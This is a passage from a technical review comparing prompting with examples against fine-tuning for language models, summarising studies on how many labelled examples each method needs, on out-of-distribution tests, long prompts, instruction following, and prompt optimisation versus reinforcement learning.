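| BoolQ | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 | never |
| AG News | 4 | 40 | 300 | 800 |
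| TREC | 6 | 30 | 250 | 600 |
| SNIPS | 7 | 30 | 50 | never |
| DBPedia | 14 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

The ICL averages have a mean of about 1,900 labels and a median of about 340, both well above the headline figure of 100. The headline figure seems to come from curves averaged over all the models, whereas the table uses the best model of each kind for each dataset. So 100 labels is roughly enough to beat a typical general model from this group, and a developer who has already found a good one will probably need more.

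"Never" means that even the full dataset was not enough. On SNIPS, fine-tuning scores higher on average from 50 labels onwards, but ICL scores vary so much between runs that a lucky prompt can still match a model trained on all of the roughly 15,000 examples.

Some of Pecher and colleagues' experimental choices favour prompting. They report ICL at its best number of examples, which was sometimes two per class when thousands were available. They also fine-tuned for at most ten epochs with batches of four or more, so a model with 50 examples got no more than 130 steps, about half of Le Scao and Rush's minimum. Longer training might have reduced the lowest break-even points further. Other choices favour fine-tuning. They used a single prompt wording, developed on Mistral-7B, for every model, and chose the ICL examples at random instead of retrieving similar ones.

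### Two classes or many

Fine-tuning overtook in-context learning with at most 300 labelled examples on all the multi-class datasets, but needed between 375 and 9,000 on the binary ones. One would expect the opposite, because the same number of labelled examples gives fewer per class when there are more classes.

This is probably because the binary tasks are harder for a small model. MRPC requires comparing sentences, CoLA requires judging grammar, and BoolQ requires understanding a passage. On BoolQ, BERT did not beat most of the other approaches even when trained on the full dataset. Sorting news by topic is easier because a few words often reveal the topic. Eight datasets are too few to separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the kind of task.

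SST2 doesn't fit this explanation, since judging the sentiment of one sentence is easy. Its high break-even point may instead reflect what the general models had already trained on. There is some evidence for this on AG News, where RoBERTa needed 300 labels to overtake Flan-T5, but only 100 to overtake the 7B models and 50 to overtake the largest group. Flan-T5 base was the hardest to beat even though it was the smallest general model, with about 250 million weights. Size can't explain that, but earlier training on AG News could. Pecher and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5 had also trained on SST2 and LLaMA-3 on SNIPS, though they could not confirm it.

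If they are right, some of the prompted models had been trained on thousands of labels from these datasets before the experiment, and n does not include them. Nobody has pretrained a model on a bank's private messages, so I expect lower break-even points for those messages than for public benchmarks of similar difficulty.

### Two results from 2022

Two older papers point in opposite directions on small budgets. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, on as many examples as GPT-3 had received in its prompts, which was 20 to 70 per dataset. Their recipe, T-Few, leaves the weights alone and multiplies some of the numbers inside the network by learned vectors:

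x becomes l ⊙ x

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of l scales the matching entry of x. Every entry of l starts at one, so the model is unchanged when training on the task mixture begins. T-Few uses the same settings and 1,000 training steps for every task, so nobody has to set aside labelled examples to choose settings for a new one.

| System | Weights | Accuracy on nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
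| T0, fine-tuned with T-Few | 11 billion | 72.4% |
| T0, no examples | 11 billion | 66.9% |
| GPT-3, ICL | 175 billion | 66.6% |
| GPT-3, ICL | 13 billion | 60.3% |
| T5+LM, ICL | 11 billion | 49.6% |

The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3 by 5.8 points despite being 16 times smaller. But it started from T0, which its developers had already fine-tuned on a large mixture of labelled tasks, and T0 was level with GPT-3 before it had any examples of the new task. T5+LM, the language model T0 was built from, was 17 points behind GPT-3. The few dozen new labels added 5.5 points, but much of the model's strength came from labels for other tasks, which n does not include.

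Liu and colleagues also designed the recipe on these nine datasets, using a smaller T0. RAFT, a set of 11 practical tasks, avoids that problem because each task has 50 labelled examples, no validation set and hidden test answers. T-Few scored 75.8% on RAFT, compared with 73.5% for humans and 62.7% for GPT-3.

T-Few also used far less compute per query, about 1.1 trillion operations compared with 1,400 trillion for GPT-3 with 41 examples in the prompt. Training T-Few cost about $2 and used as much compute as 20 of those GPT-3 queries. Caching the examples would cut GPT-3 to about 36 trillion operations per query, and at that rate T-Few's savings would offset its training compute after roughly 750 queries.

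Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, gave the advantage to prompting. They start from the point that someone who can afford 100 labels can also choose which 100 texts to label. Their method, vote-k, works like this:

1. Turn each of 3,000 unlabelled texts into a vector, and link it to its 150 nearest neighbours.
2. Pick the text with the most links from others. A link counts only a tenth as much for each chosen text that the linking text is already close to, which spreads the choices out. Repeat for a tenth of the budget.
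3. Label those texts and use them to prompt the large model on all the rest. Spend the remaining budget on texts across the range of the model's confidence, skipping the ones it is surest about.

Su and colleagues used a method called vote-k to choose which examples to label, then filled each prompt by retrieving from those examples. With 100 labels, vote-k beat random selection by an average of 5.2 points across ten datasets. They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on three tasks, with budgets from 18 to 800 labels, and in-context learning with vote-k did better on all three. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text, fine-tuning needed 1,000 labels to match what in-context learning achieved with 18 or 100. On a dialogue task, it needed 800. Using vote-k to choose the training examples did not help fine-tuning.

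The prompted models had between 6 billion and about 175 billion weights, while RoBERTa-large, the fine-tuned model on two of the tasks, has 355 million. HellaSwag also suits large language models unusually well, because the task is to continue text, as in pretraining. On MRPC, prompting with 100 labels scored 70.7%, while always answering "same meaning" scores about 68%, so a fine-tuned model that did worse than prompting had barely learned the task. The gain from choosing well which examples to label is reliable, because it comes from comparisons on the same model, but the tenfold reduction in labels compared with fine-tuning depends a lot on the choice of models.

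### Newer general models

The general models in all these studies are now old, and better ones should have raised the break-even points. The clearest recent evidence concerns Jev, a hosted model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev takes a question with a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each, with no training or examples. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how many labels a trained model needs to outperform it. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer relative of BERT, and Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. For Qwen3.5-4B they used QLoRA, which is LoRA on a compressed copy of the model.

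| Dataset | Classes | Jev's macro-F1 | Labels for DeBERTa | Labels for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 51.4 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 75.2 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (intents) | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 (intents) | 150 | 97.8 | not reached | 500–2,500 |

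Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight. A model counts as ahead here only when the 95% interval for its lead is entirely above zero. Iqbal and colleagues chose settings on a large validation set, but the DeBERTa ranges stayed the same when they repeated the experiment with a fifth of each budget held out for choosing settings. In that repeat, Qwen only matched Jev on CLINC150.

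TREC appears in both this table and the earlier one. In the older study, fine-tuning needed about 30 labels to overtake a prompt without examples, while here DeBERTa's average score passes Jev's at around 765 labels. The fine-tuned model is larger and newer this time, so the increase presumably comes from the general model. Part of it could again be due to the general model having seen TREC questions in training. Another decision model, Nimble-9B, went from 87.2 to 96.3 on TREC in a later release whose training data included public TREC questions, and TypeSafe has not published what Jev was trained on.

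The break-even points now rise with the number of classes, the reverse of the earlier pattern. More classes leave the small model with fewer examples of each, so 2,500 labels come to 833 per class on the three-class tasks and 17 on CLINC150. But Iqbal and colleagues also made the two intent tasks easier by offering only the 18 to 22 labels in the correct group. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), Jev had to choose among 76 options on a version of CLINC150 that included out-of-scope messages, and it scored 9.7 points below a trained model. A large label set therefore makes the task harder for both kinds of model, and which one loses more accuracy depends on how informative the label names are.

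Šuppa and Kopčan tested this more widely by replacing the predictor in each of 24 recent language-processing papers with Jev. Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only four of the 38 where the original had trained on the paper's labels. They most often attribute shortfalls to annotators following conventions that aren't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts promoting hate groups, but Jev applied the label literally. A direct test gave this explanation only modest support. Writing the conventions into the question raised scores by 2.5 points, while a full automatic search over question wordings raised them by 14.4.

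With 500 training labels and a separate validation set, fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa closed a median 59% of the gap between Jev and the original methods. On most of the tasks in that experiment, they therefore needed fewer than 500 labels to match an unassisted Jev. Using the same labels to optimise Jev's questions and calibrate its answers closed 72% of the gap, so labels can help a prompted model as much as a fine-tuned one, even if the prompted model never sees them as examples.

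Results on political texts are similar. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), DeBERTa fine-tuned on 500 labelled pairs beat the best prompting method at scoring how much a speaker was grandstanding. In scoring fear of immigration, an 8B Llama model fine-tuned on 500 pairs nearly matched a 72B Qwen model with five examples in its prompt. A year later, Šuppa and Kopčan ran a newer model, Jev, on the immigration pairs, and its correlation with the human scores was 0.79. The original paper's best prompt without examples reached 0.74 and its fine-tuned method 0.91, so Jev closed a little over a quarter of the gap.

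Frontier chat models still trail smaller fine-tuned models on some tasks. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared GPT-5 models and Claude Opus 4.6 with a LoRA-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama. The best prompted result, from Claude with five examples, was 3.7 points behind the small model on one dataset and 3.3 on the other. Five examples is a short prompt, though, and we can't infer from these figures where the two learning curves would cross.

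These results suggest that break-even points have risen into the thousands for some tasks with mostly self-explanatory labels, such as question types and everyday intents. They are still in the low hundreds for hate speech and financial sentiment, where annotators' judgements are harder to guess.

### Generation, and larger models to fine-tune

Pecher and colleagues recommend prompting for tasks that involve writing text, arguing that fine-tuning would require an extensive dataset. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2026) fine-tuned models for a writing task that didn't require one. The task, which comes from market research, is to read product reviews and write down the need behind each complaint, for example "Able to see what surface areas I have already covered" for a wood stain. The fine-tuning examples came from ten other kinds of product. Quality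 improved as the number of examples rose from 75 to 600 and then levelled off, and a model with 0.6 billion weights did about as well as one with 14 billion.

In a blind test on reviews known to contain a need, professionals accepted 92% of the fine-tuned model's statements as proper customer needs, compared with 81% of the human analysts' and 33% of the unmodified model's. Prompts with ten examples and detailed instructions also fell short on this measure, according to a classifier trained on the professionals' ratings. The main model, Vicuna 13B, dates from 2023, so a current model might do better with a prompt. Fine-tuning plateaued early, at a number of examples that would fit in many modern prompts. *Train After You Measure* (2026) found an even earlier plateau in a 0.8B model fine-tuned to sort a single user's email. The gains nearly stopped at about 300 labels, and accuracy then fell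 slightly.

Better open models have reduced the number of labels that fine-tuning needs. With 100 labels on CLINC150, fewer than one per class, DeBERTa scored 76.3 points below Jev, while Qwen scored only 2.6 points below. DeBERTa had to learn every class from its examples, whereas Qwen could already read the options. On TREC, Qwen's average score passed Jev's at roughly 150 labels, about a fifth of what DeBERTa needed. Šuppa and Kopčan fine-tuned a 27B Qwen model with LoRA on their 500 labels, which closed 97% of the gap to the original methods. But a model of that size is hardly a small specialist, and its owner could just as well have put the 500 examples in a prompt.

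## The same model prompted and fine-tuned on the same examples

When the same model is both prompted and fine-tuned, differences between models can't explain a gap in the results. The gap still depends on the experimenter's choices for each method, such as the learning rate or the output layer, and on the choice of model, since some models make better use of a prompt than others.

### Sixteen examples and an unfamiliar test

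Fine-tuned models once had a reputation for doing badly on data unlike their training examples. Much of the evidence came from comparing different models, such as a prompted GPT-3 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has about a five-hundredth as many weights. Mosbach and colleagues instead compared the two methods on the same models, using seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights that Meta had pretrained on the same text. They prompted and fine-tuned each model with the same 16 examples, and repeated this with ten different sets of 16. The fine-tuned models answered in words, so there was no new output layer to train.

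The in-distribution tests were RTE and MNLI, reduced to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs deliberately written to share words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", so a model that predicts entailment whenever the words match will get this pair wrong. Guessing scores 50%.

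Comparing models of different sizes easily reproduces fine-tuning's old reputation for doing worse than prompting. The 350-million-weight model fine-tuned on RTE scored 9 points lower on HANS than the prompted 30-billion-weight model. But when both models were prompted, the small one scored 10 points lower, so it did 1 point better with fine-tuning than with prompting.

The table shows fine-tuning's accuracy minus prompting's, in points, for the three largest models. Each fine-tuning run produced a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), and the result depends on which one the experimenter keeps. Mosbach and colleagues tried keeping either the checkpoint most accurate on the in-distribution test data or the one most accurate on HANS.

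| Model | Checkpoint chosen on | RTE | HANS after RTE | MNLI | HANS after MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B | RTE or MNLI | +1 | +12 | −1 | +9 |
| 6.7B | HANS | −1 | +15 | −6 | +12 |
| 13B | RTE or MNLI | 0 | +11 | −3 | +8 |
| 13B | HANS | −2 | +14 | −7 | +11 |
| 30B | RTE or MNLI | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| 30B | HANS | −2 | +6 | −10 | +10 |

Fine-tuning's large leads at 6.7B are mostly leads over chance, because prompted models of that size and smaller scored about 50% on HANS. Only the 30B model benefited much from its prompt, and at that size fine-tuning leads only when the checkpoint is chosen using HANS labels. The 30B checkpoints chosen that way scored 10 points higher than prompting on HANS but 10 points lower on MNLI.

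A developer can't choose checkpoints on the test set. Mosbach and colleagues concede that their setup is unrealistic, since anyone with that much labelled data would do better to train on it. They found that 50 HANS examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones, with a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on the 50 and accuracy on the full set. Under the counting rule of Perez, Kiela and Cho, however, the experiment then uses 66 examples, and the developer also has to know in advance how future data will differ from the training data. Keeping the last checkpoint needs no extra labels. It often worked well on HANS after training on RTE, but usually worked badly after training on MNLI.

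The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because longer training might have helped the fine-tuned models. With 16 examples and batches of 32, forty epochs give at most 40 gradient steps, far fewer than the 250 that Le Scao and Rush treated as a minimum.

A second family of models, Pythia, gave similar results on RTE. When checkpoints were chosen by in-distribution performance, fine-tuning scored 0 to 8 points higher than prompting on HANS at the same model size. Together, these results leave no good reason to think that fine-tuning is generally weak out of distribution, but they are weaker evidence that it is better than prompting there. They also can't show where the two methods break even, because no prompt held more than 32 examples. Fine-tuning on up to 128 examples made the larger models more accurate both in-distribution and on HANS, while the smallest models improved in-distribution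 but stayed near chance on HANS.

### Prompts with two thousand examples

Bertsch and colleagues could test many more examples because their prompts were longer. They used five classification datasets and SAMSum, a set of text-message conversations to summarise, but compared prompting with fine-tuning only on the classification tasks. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, but gave the long prompts to versions of Llama-2 that other groups had trained further to read 32,000 or 80,000 tokens, so the two methods did not start from exactly the same weights. On short prompts these versions performed about as well as the original, which suggests that the mismatch is minor.

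The table shows ICL's best accuracy with randomly chosen examples, averaged over ten shuffles of the training data. The last column shows the smallest tested number of examples that reached 95% of the long-window model's best accuracy.

| Dataset | Labels | 4,000-token window | 80,000-token window | Most examples shown | Examples for 95% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 2,000 | 75 |
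| TREC-fine (finer types) | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 2,000 | 500 |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 2,000 | 500 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 1,750 | 750 |
| Clinic-150 (requests) | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

With few examples, ICL generally beat LoRA. Full fine-tuning usually performed best once it had far more data than a prompt could hold, though on Clinic-150 it was never best when the methods had the same number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues say fine-tuning needs slightly more data than ICL, which seems about right for these tasks. They add that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may still be better than prompting with 1,000 when running costs matter.

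They trained for 30 epochs, measured test accuracy after each one and kept the best score. With 250 test messages, picking the best of 30 noisy scores probably adds a point or two to fine-tuning's accuracy, so ICL's wins are, if anything, understated. However, they tuned the learning rate and the LoRA rank only on Banking77 and used the same settings everywhere else, so the results on Clinic-150 may be somewhat below what fine-tuning can do.

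More examples helped stronger models less. Bertsch and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 Clinic-150 examples. Accuracy rose but levelled off early, and some of the rise came from the models learning which labels were valid. The researchers ran each test once and did not fine-tune either model for comparison.

### The classification head and the number of labels

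One test by Bertsch and colleagues bears on whether their classification head held fine-tuning back. They compared LoRA models whose heads started from random weights with models whose heads started, as in their main experiments, from pretrained output weights. The pretrained start helped a lot with few examples, but the difference shrank to almost nothing as the training sets grew.

So a poor starting point for the head can explain some of fine-tuning's deficit with a hundred examples, but probably not with thousands. Stopping training too soon isn't a good explanation either, because the model fitted its training data perfectly in nearly all the runs. The problem was how well it generalised from those examples.

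That doesn't fully rule out the classification head as a cause, because both versions had one. A prompt shows the model the full name of every label it contains, such as "improve credit score", while a head starts with information from at most the first token of each name. Bertsch and colleagues did not try the direct test, which would be to fine-tune Llama-2 to write out the full label. Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned their model to write its answers, and fine-tuning beat prompting in some of their tests on Big-Bench Hard, but those tasks don't have as many as 151 labels.

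A comparison with BERT-Large suggests that a model with a classification head does not always need so much data. Casanueva and colleagues' BERT-Large scored 83.4% after fine-tuning on 770 Banking77 messages. The long-window Llama-2 needed 750 messages in its prompt to reach about 84%, which is 95% of its best accuracy. The two experiments used different test samples, and Casanueva and colleagues balanced their labels, but the much smaller fine-tuned model reached similar accuracy with about as many labelled messages. Fine-tuned Llama-2 may therefore have needed more data partly because these settings did not suit it well.

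The Clinic-150 result also seems to conflict with Pecher and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning overtakes ICL early on multi-class tasks. However, their tasks had at most 14 classes and their prompts were short, and prompt length matters a great deal when there are many labels. Llama-2's original window held about 145 Clinic-150 examples, fewer than one per label, and the model scored 60.9%. The longer window added 28 points there and 32 on Banking77, but only 8 on TREC, which has six labels. Having many labels therefore hurts prompting badly when prompts are short. Long prompts remove much of that handicap, while fine-tuning still has difficulty learning many labels from few examples.

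ICL needs more examples when a task has many labels. Bertsch and colleagues removed a random half of the labels and measured what share of the long context window the model needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy. The share fell from 50% to 23% on Clinic-150 and from 43% to 29% on Banking77. On TREC-fine it rose from 25% to 32%, so the number of labels isn't the only factor. How easily the model can guess a label's meaning from its name probably matters too.

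### What the model does with a long prompt

A thousand examples in a prompt could help in two ways. The model might infer a better general rule from all of them together, or it might retrieve the few that resemble the new message. Bertsch and colleagues tried to separate these effects by restricting the model's attention. They divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two before it and the first in the prompt. The new message could still attend to every example.

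With 500 Banking77 examples in blocks of 50, accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 80.0% with ordinary attention. When each block could draw only on itself, accuracy fell to 18.7%. Accuracy was near zero when blocks held fewer than ten examples. With about ten or more examples per block, adding blocks raised accuracy a lot, even though no example could draw on more of its neighbours than before.

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly by giving the model more examples relevant to the new message. This fits their result on Banking77, where a short prompt of retrieved examples beat the best long prompt of random ones. If ICL works largely by looking up similar examples, each extra example should help only with messages that resemble it, and the gains should shrink once most messages have a close match in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes how the model handles every message,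 so its gains need not shrink for the same reason.

The restriction is milder than it sounds, because with blocks of 50, the model can still use up to 199 other examples when it processes one late in the prompt. That is plenty for working out the task. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need access to all the other examples when processing each one, but it doesn't measure how much access to the first two hundred helps.

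### Learning to follow instructions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on a much more open task than classification, which has one right answer per input. The task was to turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that answers requests. The examples came from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests with answers by GPT-4-Turbo. Mistral-7B-v0.2 was prompted with up to about 50 of these long examples, the most its context window holds, and Llama-3.1-8B with up to 250. Fine-tuning used between 3 and 4,000 examples.

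The scores come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 marks every answer out of ten. On the first question of each pair, prompting and fine-tuning scored almost the same for Mistral with up to 50 examples. After that, no more examples fit in the prompt, but fine-tuning kept improving as more were added.

With Llama, by contrast, ICL outperformed fine-tuning from 3 to 30 examples and scored highest with 20 to 30. It then stopped improving, and its score fell slightly beyond 100 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 or 4,000 examples, roughly a hundred times as many, to match ICL's best score. The near parity between the two methods up to 50 examples was therefore specific to Mistral and doesn't hold for instruction following in general.

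The plateau also appeared on AlpacaEval 2.0, a larger test with 805 requests. Llama's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo was 3.0% with no examples, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty. One likely reason is that the examples mostly show the model what a good answer looks like, and a few are enough for that. On the first MT-Bench question, Llama scored 6.3 with no examples, 6.8 when given only the answers from three hand-written examples, and 7.0 when given the questions too.

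The hundredfold gap depends partly on the training settings. Zhao and colleagues used six epochs and small batches for up to 300 examples, then fifteen epochs and much larger batches for 1,000 or more. Those settings give about 230 gradient steps for 300 examples but only about 120 for 1,000. They also used the same learning rate for every training set size, and it was less than half the rate Mosbach and colleagues used. Better settings might well have let fine-tuning catch up with fewer examples.

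Fine-tuning Mistral on three examples still moved its next-token probabilities further from the base model's than putting three examples in the prompt did. The prompt mostly affected the first few tokens of an answer. Zhao and colleagues always kept the last checkpoint, so unlike the two earlier studies, they did not use test data to improve the fine-tuning results.

The follow-up questions separated the methods more clearly. Fine-tuning on more examples raised the second score, while adding examples to the prompt lowered it, eventually below the base model's score with no prompt. None of the SkillMix examples contained a follow-up, so this was a mild out-of-distribution test, which fine-tuning passed. The prompted model seems to have copied the one-question format too literally. This is fairly easy to fix, since extending three of the prompt's examples to two questions each raised Llama's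 second score from 5.3 to 6.4. Fine-tuning is safer for developers who don't know what real conversations look like, but those who do can avoid most of this loss by matching the prompt's examples to them.

Examples from Evol-Instruct, an older synthetic dataset, gave lower scores than SkillMix examples at every size, both in the prompt and in fine-tuning. Sample efficiency therefore depends partly on the quality of the examples, and a break-even point measured with carefully written ones may not hold for examples from a company's logs.

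### Three examples against five thousand

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme ratio in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*. They compared ICL with fine-tuning on MagpieMath, a set of maths problems with solutions by a 72-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in maths. Three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while ICL got worse. In a separate test with a million-token window, accuracy fell sharply beyond 900 examples.

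Taken literally, this would make prompting more than 1,600 times as sample-efficient at that level of accuracy, but the comparison depends on how well the models were fine-tuned. Hu, Lian and colleagues updated all the weights for two epochs in batches of 32, at an ordinary learning rate. For 5,000 examples this gives about 310 steps, which looks adequate. For small training sets it looks much too short. With 500 examples there would be about 32 steps, and the learning rate would still be warming up for the first 20. They report no search over settings, so the ones they used may also suit some of the models poorly.

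The starting models matter more. All of them were instruction-tuned and could already solve many maths problems. Training them on five thousand more solutions by another model may improve them little, and can even make them worse at what they already do well. If performance barely changes over the first few thousand fine-tuning examples, a tiny advantage for the prompt corresponds to thousands of examples, much as in Le Scao and Rush's MNLI results.

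So "three examples equal 5,000" is best read as showing how little this fine-tuning achieved at first. It doesn't carry over to a task like Banking77, where the model can't know the bank's categories without being shown them, and three examples would leave at least 74 of the 77 labels unseen.

### Learning from scored attempts

All the studies described so far give the model correct outputs to learn from. A model can also learn from automatic scores of its own attempts, such as whether the code it writes passes tests. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses these scores to change the weights, while prompt optimisation uses them to rewrite the prompt. The rewritten prompt is usually a page of instructions instead of a list of labelled examples, so prompt optimisation isn't strictly ICL, but it raises the same question of what a developer gains by leaving the weights alone.

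A widely used form of RL, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. If attempt i gets score rᵢ, and the group has mean score r̄ and standard deviation σ, the attempt's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. As *P^2O* (2026) points out, a group in which every attempt gets the same score provides no learning signal, because no attempt in it is better than average. This happens often on hard problems. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts and makes eight attempts per problem, all eight fail in about 66% of groups.

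Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argued that an attempt contains far more information than its score. Their prompt optimiser works like this:

1. Start from a simple prompt, and split the available problems into a feedback set and a validation set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates. Only prompts that do best on at least one validation problem are eligible, and those that do best on many are more likely to come up.
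3. Run it on a few feedback problems, and record the model's reasoning, its score and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message.
4. Show all this to a language model, and ask it to diagnose the failures and write a better prompt.
5. Try the new prompt on the same few problems. If it does better than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
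6. Repeat until the budget of attempts runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

Keeping every prompt that is best at something, and not just the best overall, stops the search from settling too early on one approach.

GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average, and by up to 20%, on six tasks with Qwen3-8B, an open model. The tasks included competition maths, answering questions from several documents, and following detailed formatting instructions. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer (about 700).

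However, a count of attempts measures computation more than data, because one labelled example can support hundreds of attempts. The two methods also get different feedback from each attempt. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, while the error messages GEPA can use may show which line went wrong. This is a real advantage of GEPA where such messages exist, so the ratio of 35 reflects the richer feedback as well as the choice between prompts and weights. The count also leaves out the calls to the language model that rewrites the prompts.

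Later work suggests that GEPA improves quickly but levels off at a lower score. *GFlowPO* (2026) introduced a rival optimiser that trains a separate model to write prompts. The rival spends its first 400 prompt evaluations collecting example prompts, so GEPA looks competitive early on. On the Letters List task, GEPA finished at 77.0% and the rival at 95.3%. Neither optimiser changes the task model's weights, so the gap shows a limit of GEPA's search and is not yet evidence that a prompt can't solve the task.

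Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), who include GEPA's first author, give more direct evidence in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. They write that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from updating the weights. They compared GEPA and RL with a combination of the two, mostly on Qwen3-8B. The combination runs GEPA, does six RL updates with the new prompts, and then runs GEPA again on the updated model. For RL and the combination, they fitted a curve to the validation accuracy to estimate the level that accuracy was approaching.

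| Task | RL, final level | RL with GEPA, final level | Reduction in steps to reach RL's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of code | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3.0 times |
| Maths | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4 times |
| Checking claims against several documents (hard) | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3.0 times |

The reduction in steps overstates the reduction in computation, because GEPA also makes attempts between the RL updates. The final levels are partly extrapolations beyond the end of training. But the methods ranked differently in the two papers, and a plausible reason is the length of training. Agrawal and colleagues stopped GRPO after 24,000 attempts, whereas Tiwari and colleagues let RL run until it levelled off or reached 1,500 steps. If GEPA improves quickly and then levels off, while RL improves slowly but reaches a higher level, GEPA will score higher in experiments that stop early.

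## How far prompting improves as examples are added

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of very long prompts. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds and sometimes thousands of examples. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) describes substantial improvements on summarising, reasoning and translation, including translation into Bemba and Kurdish. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of examples did about as well as fine-tuning on some tasks, including translation. It adds that the longest prompt was not always the best, and that most of the examples came from the same source as the test questions.

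These results seem to contradict the view that prompting levels off early, but later studies have again found plateaus, anywhere from four to about four thousand examples.

Performance can stop improving because the prompt has filled the context window, so the effect of more examples is unknown. It can also level off because the task is already solved and no method could do much better. In other cases, neither limit has been reached, but the model fails to use the additional examples. Only this last case is a real weakness of prompting. The best way to detect it is to give the same examples to another learner and see whether it keeps improving, which would show that the additional examples still contained something useful.

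### Banking77 up to the end of the window

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 5,390 Banking77 messages, or 70 for each of the 77 labels. They report that accuracy improved steadily and then leveled off at 50 to 70 messages per label.

The evidence for a plateau is weak. The prompt sizes listed jump from five messages per label to 50, and 5,390 messages fill the model's 128,000-token window. With randomly chosen messages, accuracy was 80.8% at 3,850 messages and 82.3% at 5,390. Reordering the prompt changed accuracy by two or three points, so this 1.5-point gain may be noise. If the gain is real, accuracy was still rising by about three points per doubling of the number of messages.

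There was also room for higher accuracy on Banking77. Bertsch and colleagues got 88.1% from the older Llama-2 7B with at most 1,750 messages, though they restricted the model to valid labels, which may explain part of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning scored only 35.9% with all 5,390 messages. Given how well Llama-2 did, details of the prompt and the scoring probably matter a lot here.

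Llama-3.3-70B did better than the 8B model with few examples, but the gap narrowed as the prompt grew, and the larger model's accuracy dropped at the largest prompt size. Upasani and colleagues call this "over-conditioning". A nearly full context window may also have contributed. Salim and colleagues tested two models with million-token windows and saw marked drops once the examples took up between half and all of the window. But this can't be the only cause of the 70B model's drop, because the 8B model had the same window and its accuracy did not drop.

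### What the first few examples teach

On other tasks the 70B model levelled off with most of its window empty. These are its scores from Upasani and colleagues (accuracy, except for an overlap score on DROP and on translation):

| Task | No examples | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
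| SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| Translation from English to German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

With four examples, the model's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 39% to 94%. The examples must mostly have shown it how to write its answer, since four are too few to teach it that much science, and after that there was little left to learn. But on SWDE and DROP, scores were still rising at 32 examples.

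Much longer prompts don't help on well-covered subjects either. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* compares eight examples with 250 to 400 on two sets of maths problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average score fell from 79.3% to 78.0%, partly because the model made more formatting errors after long prompts.

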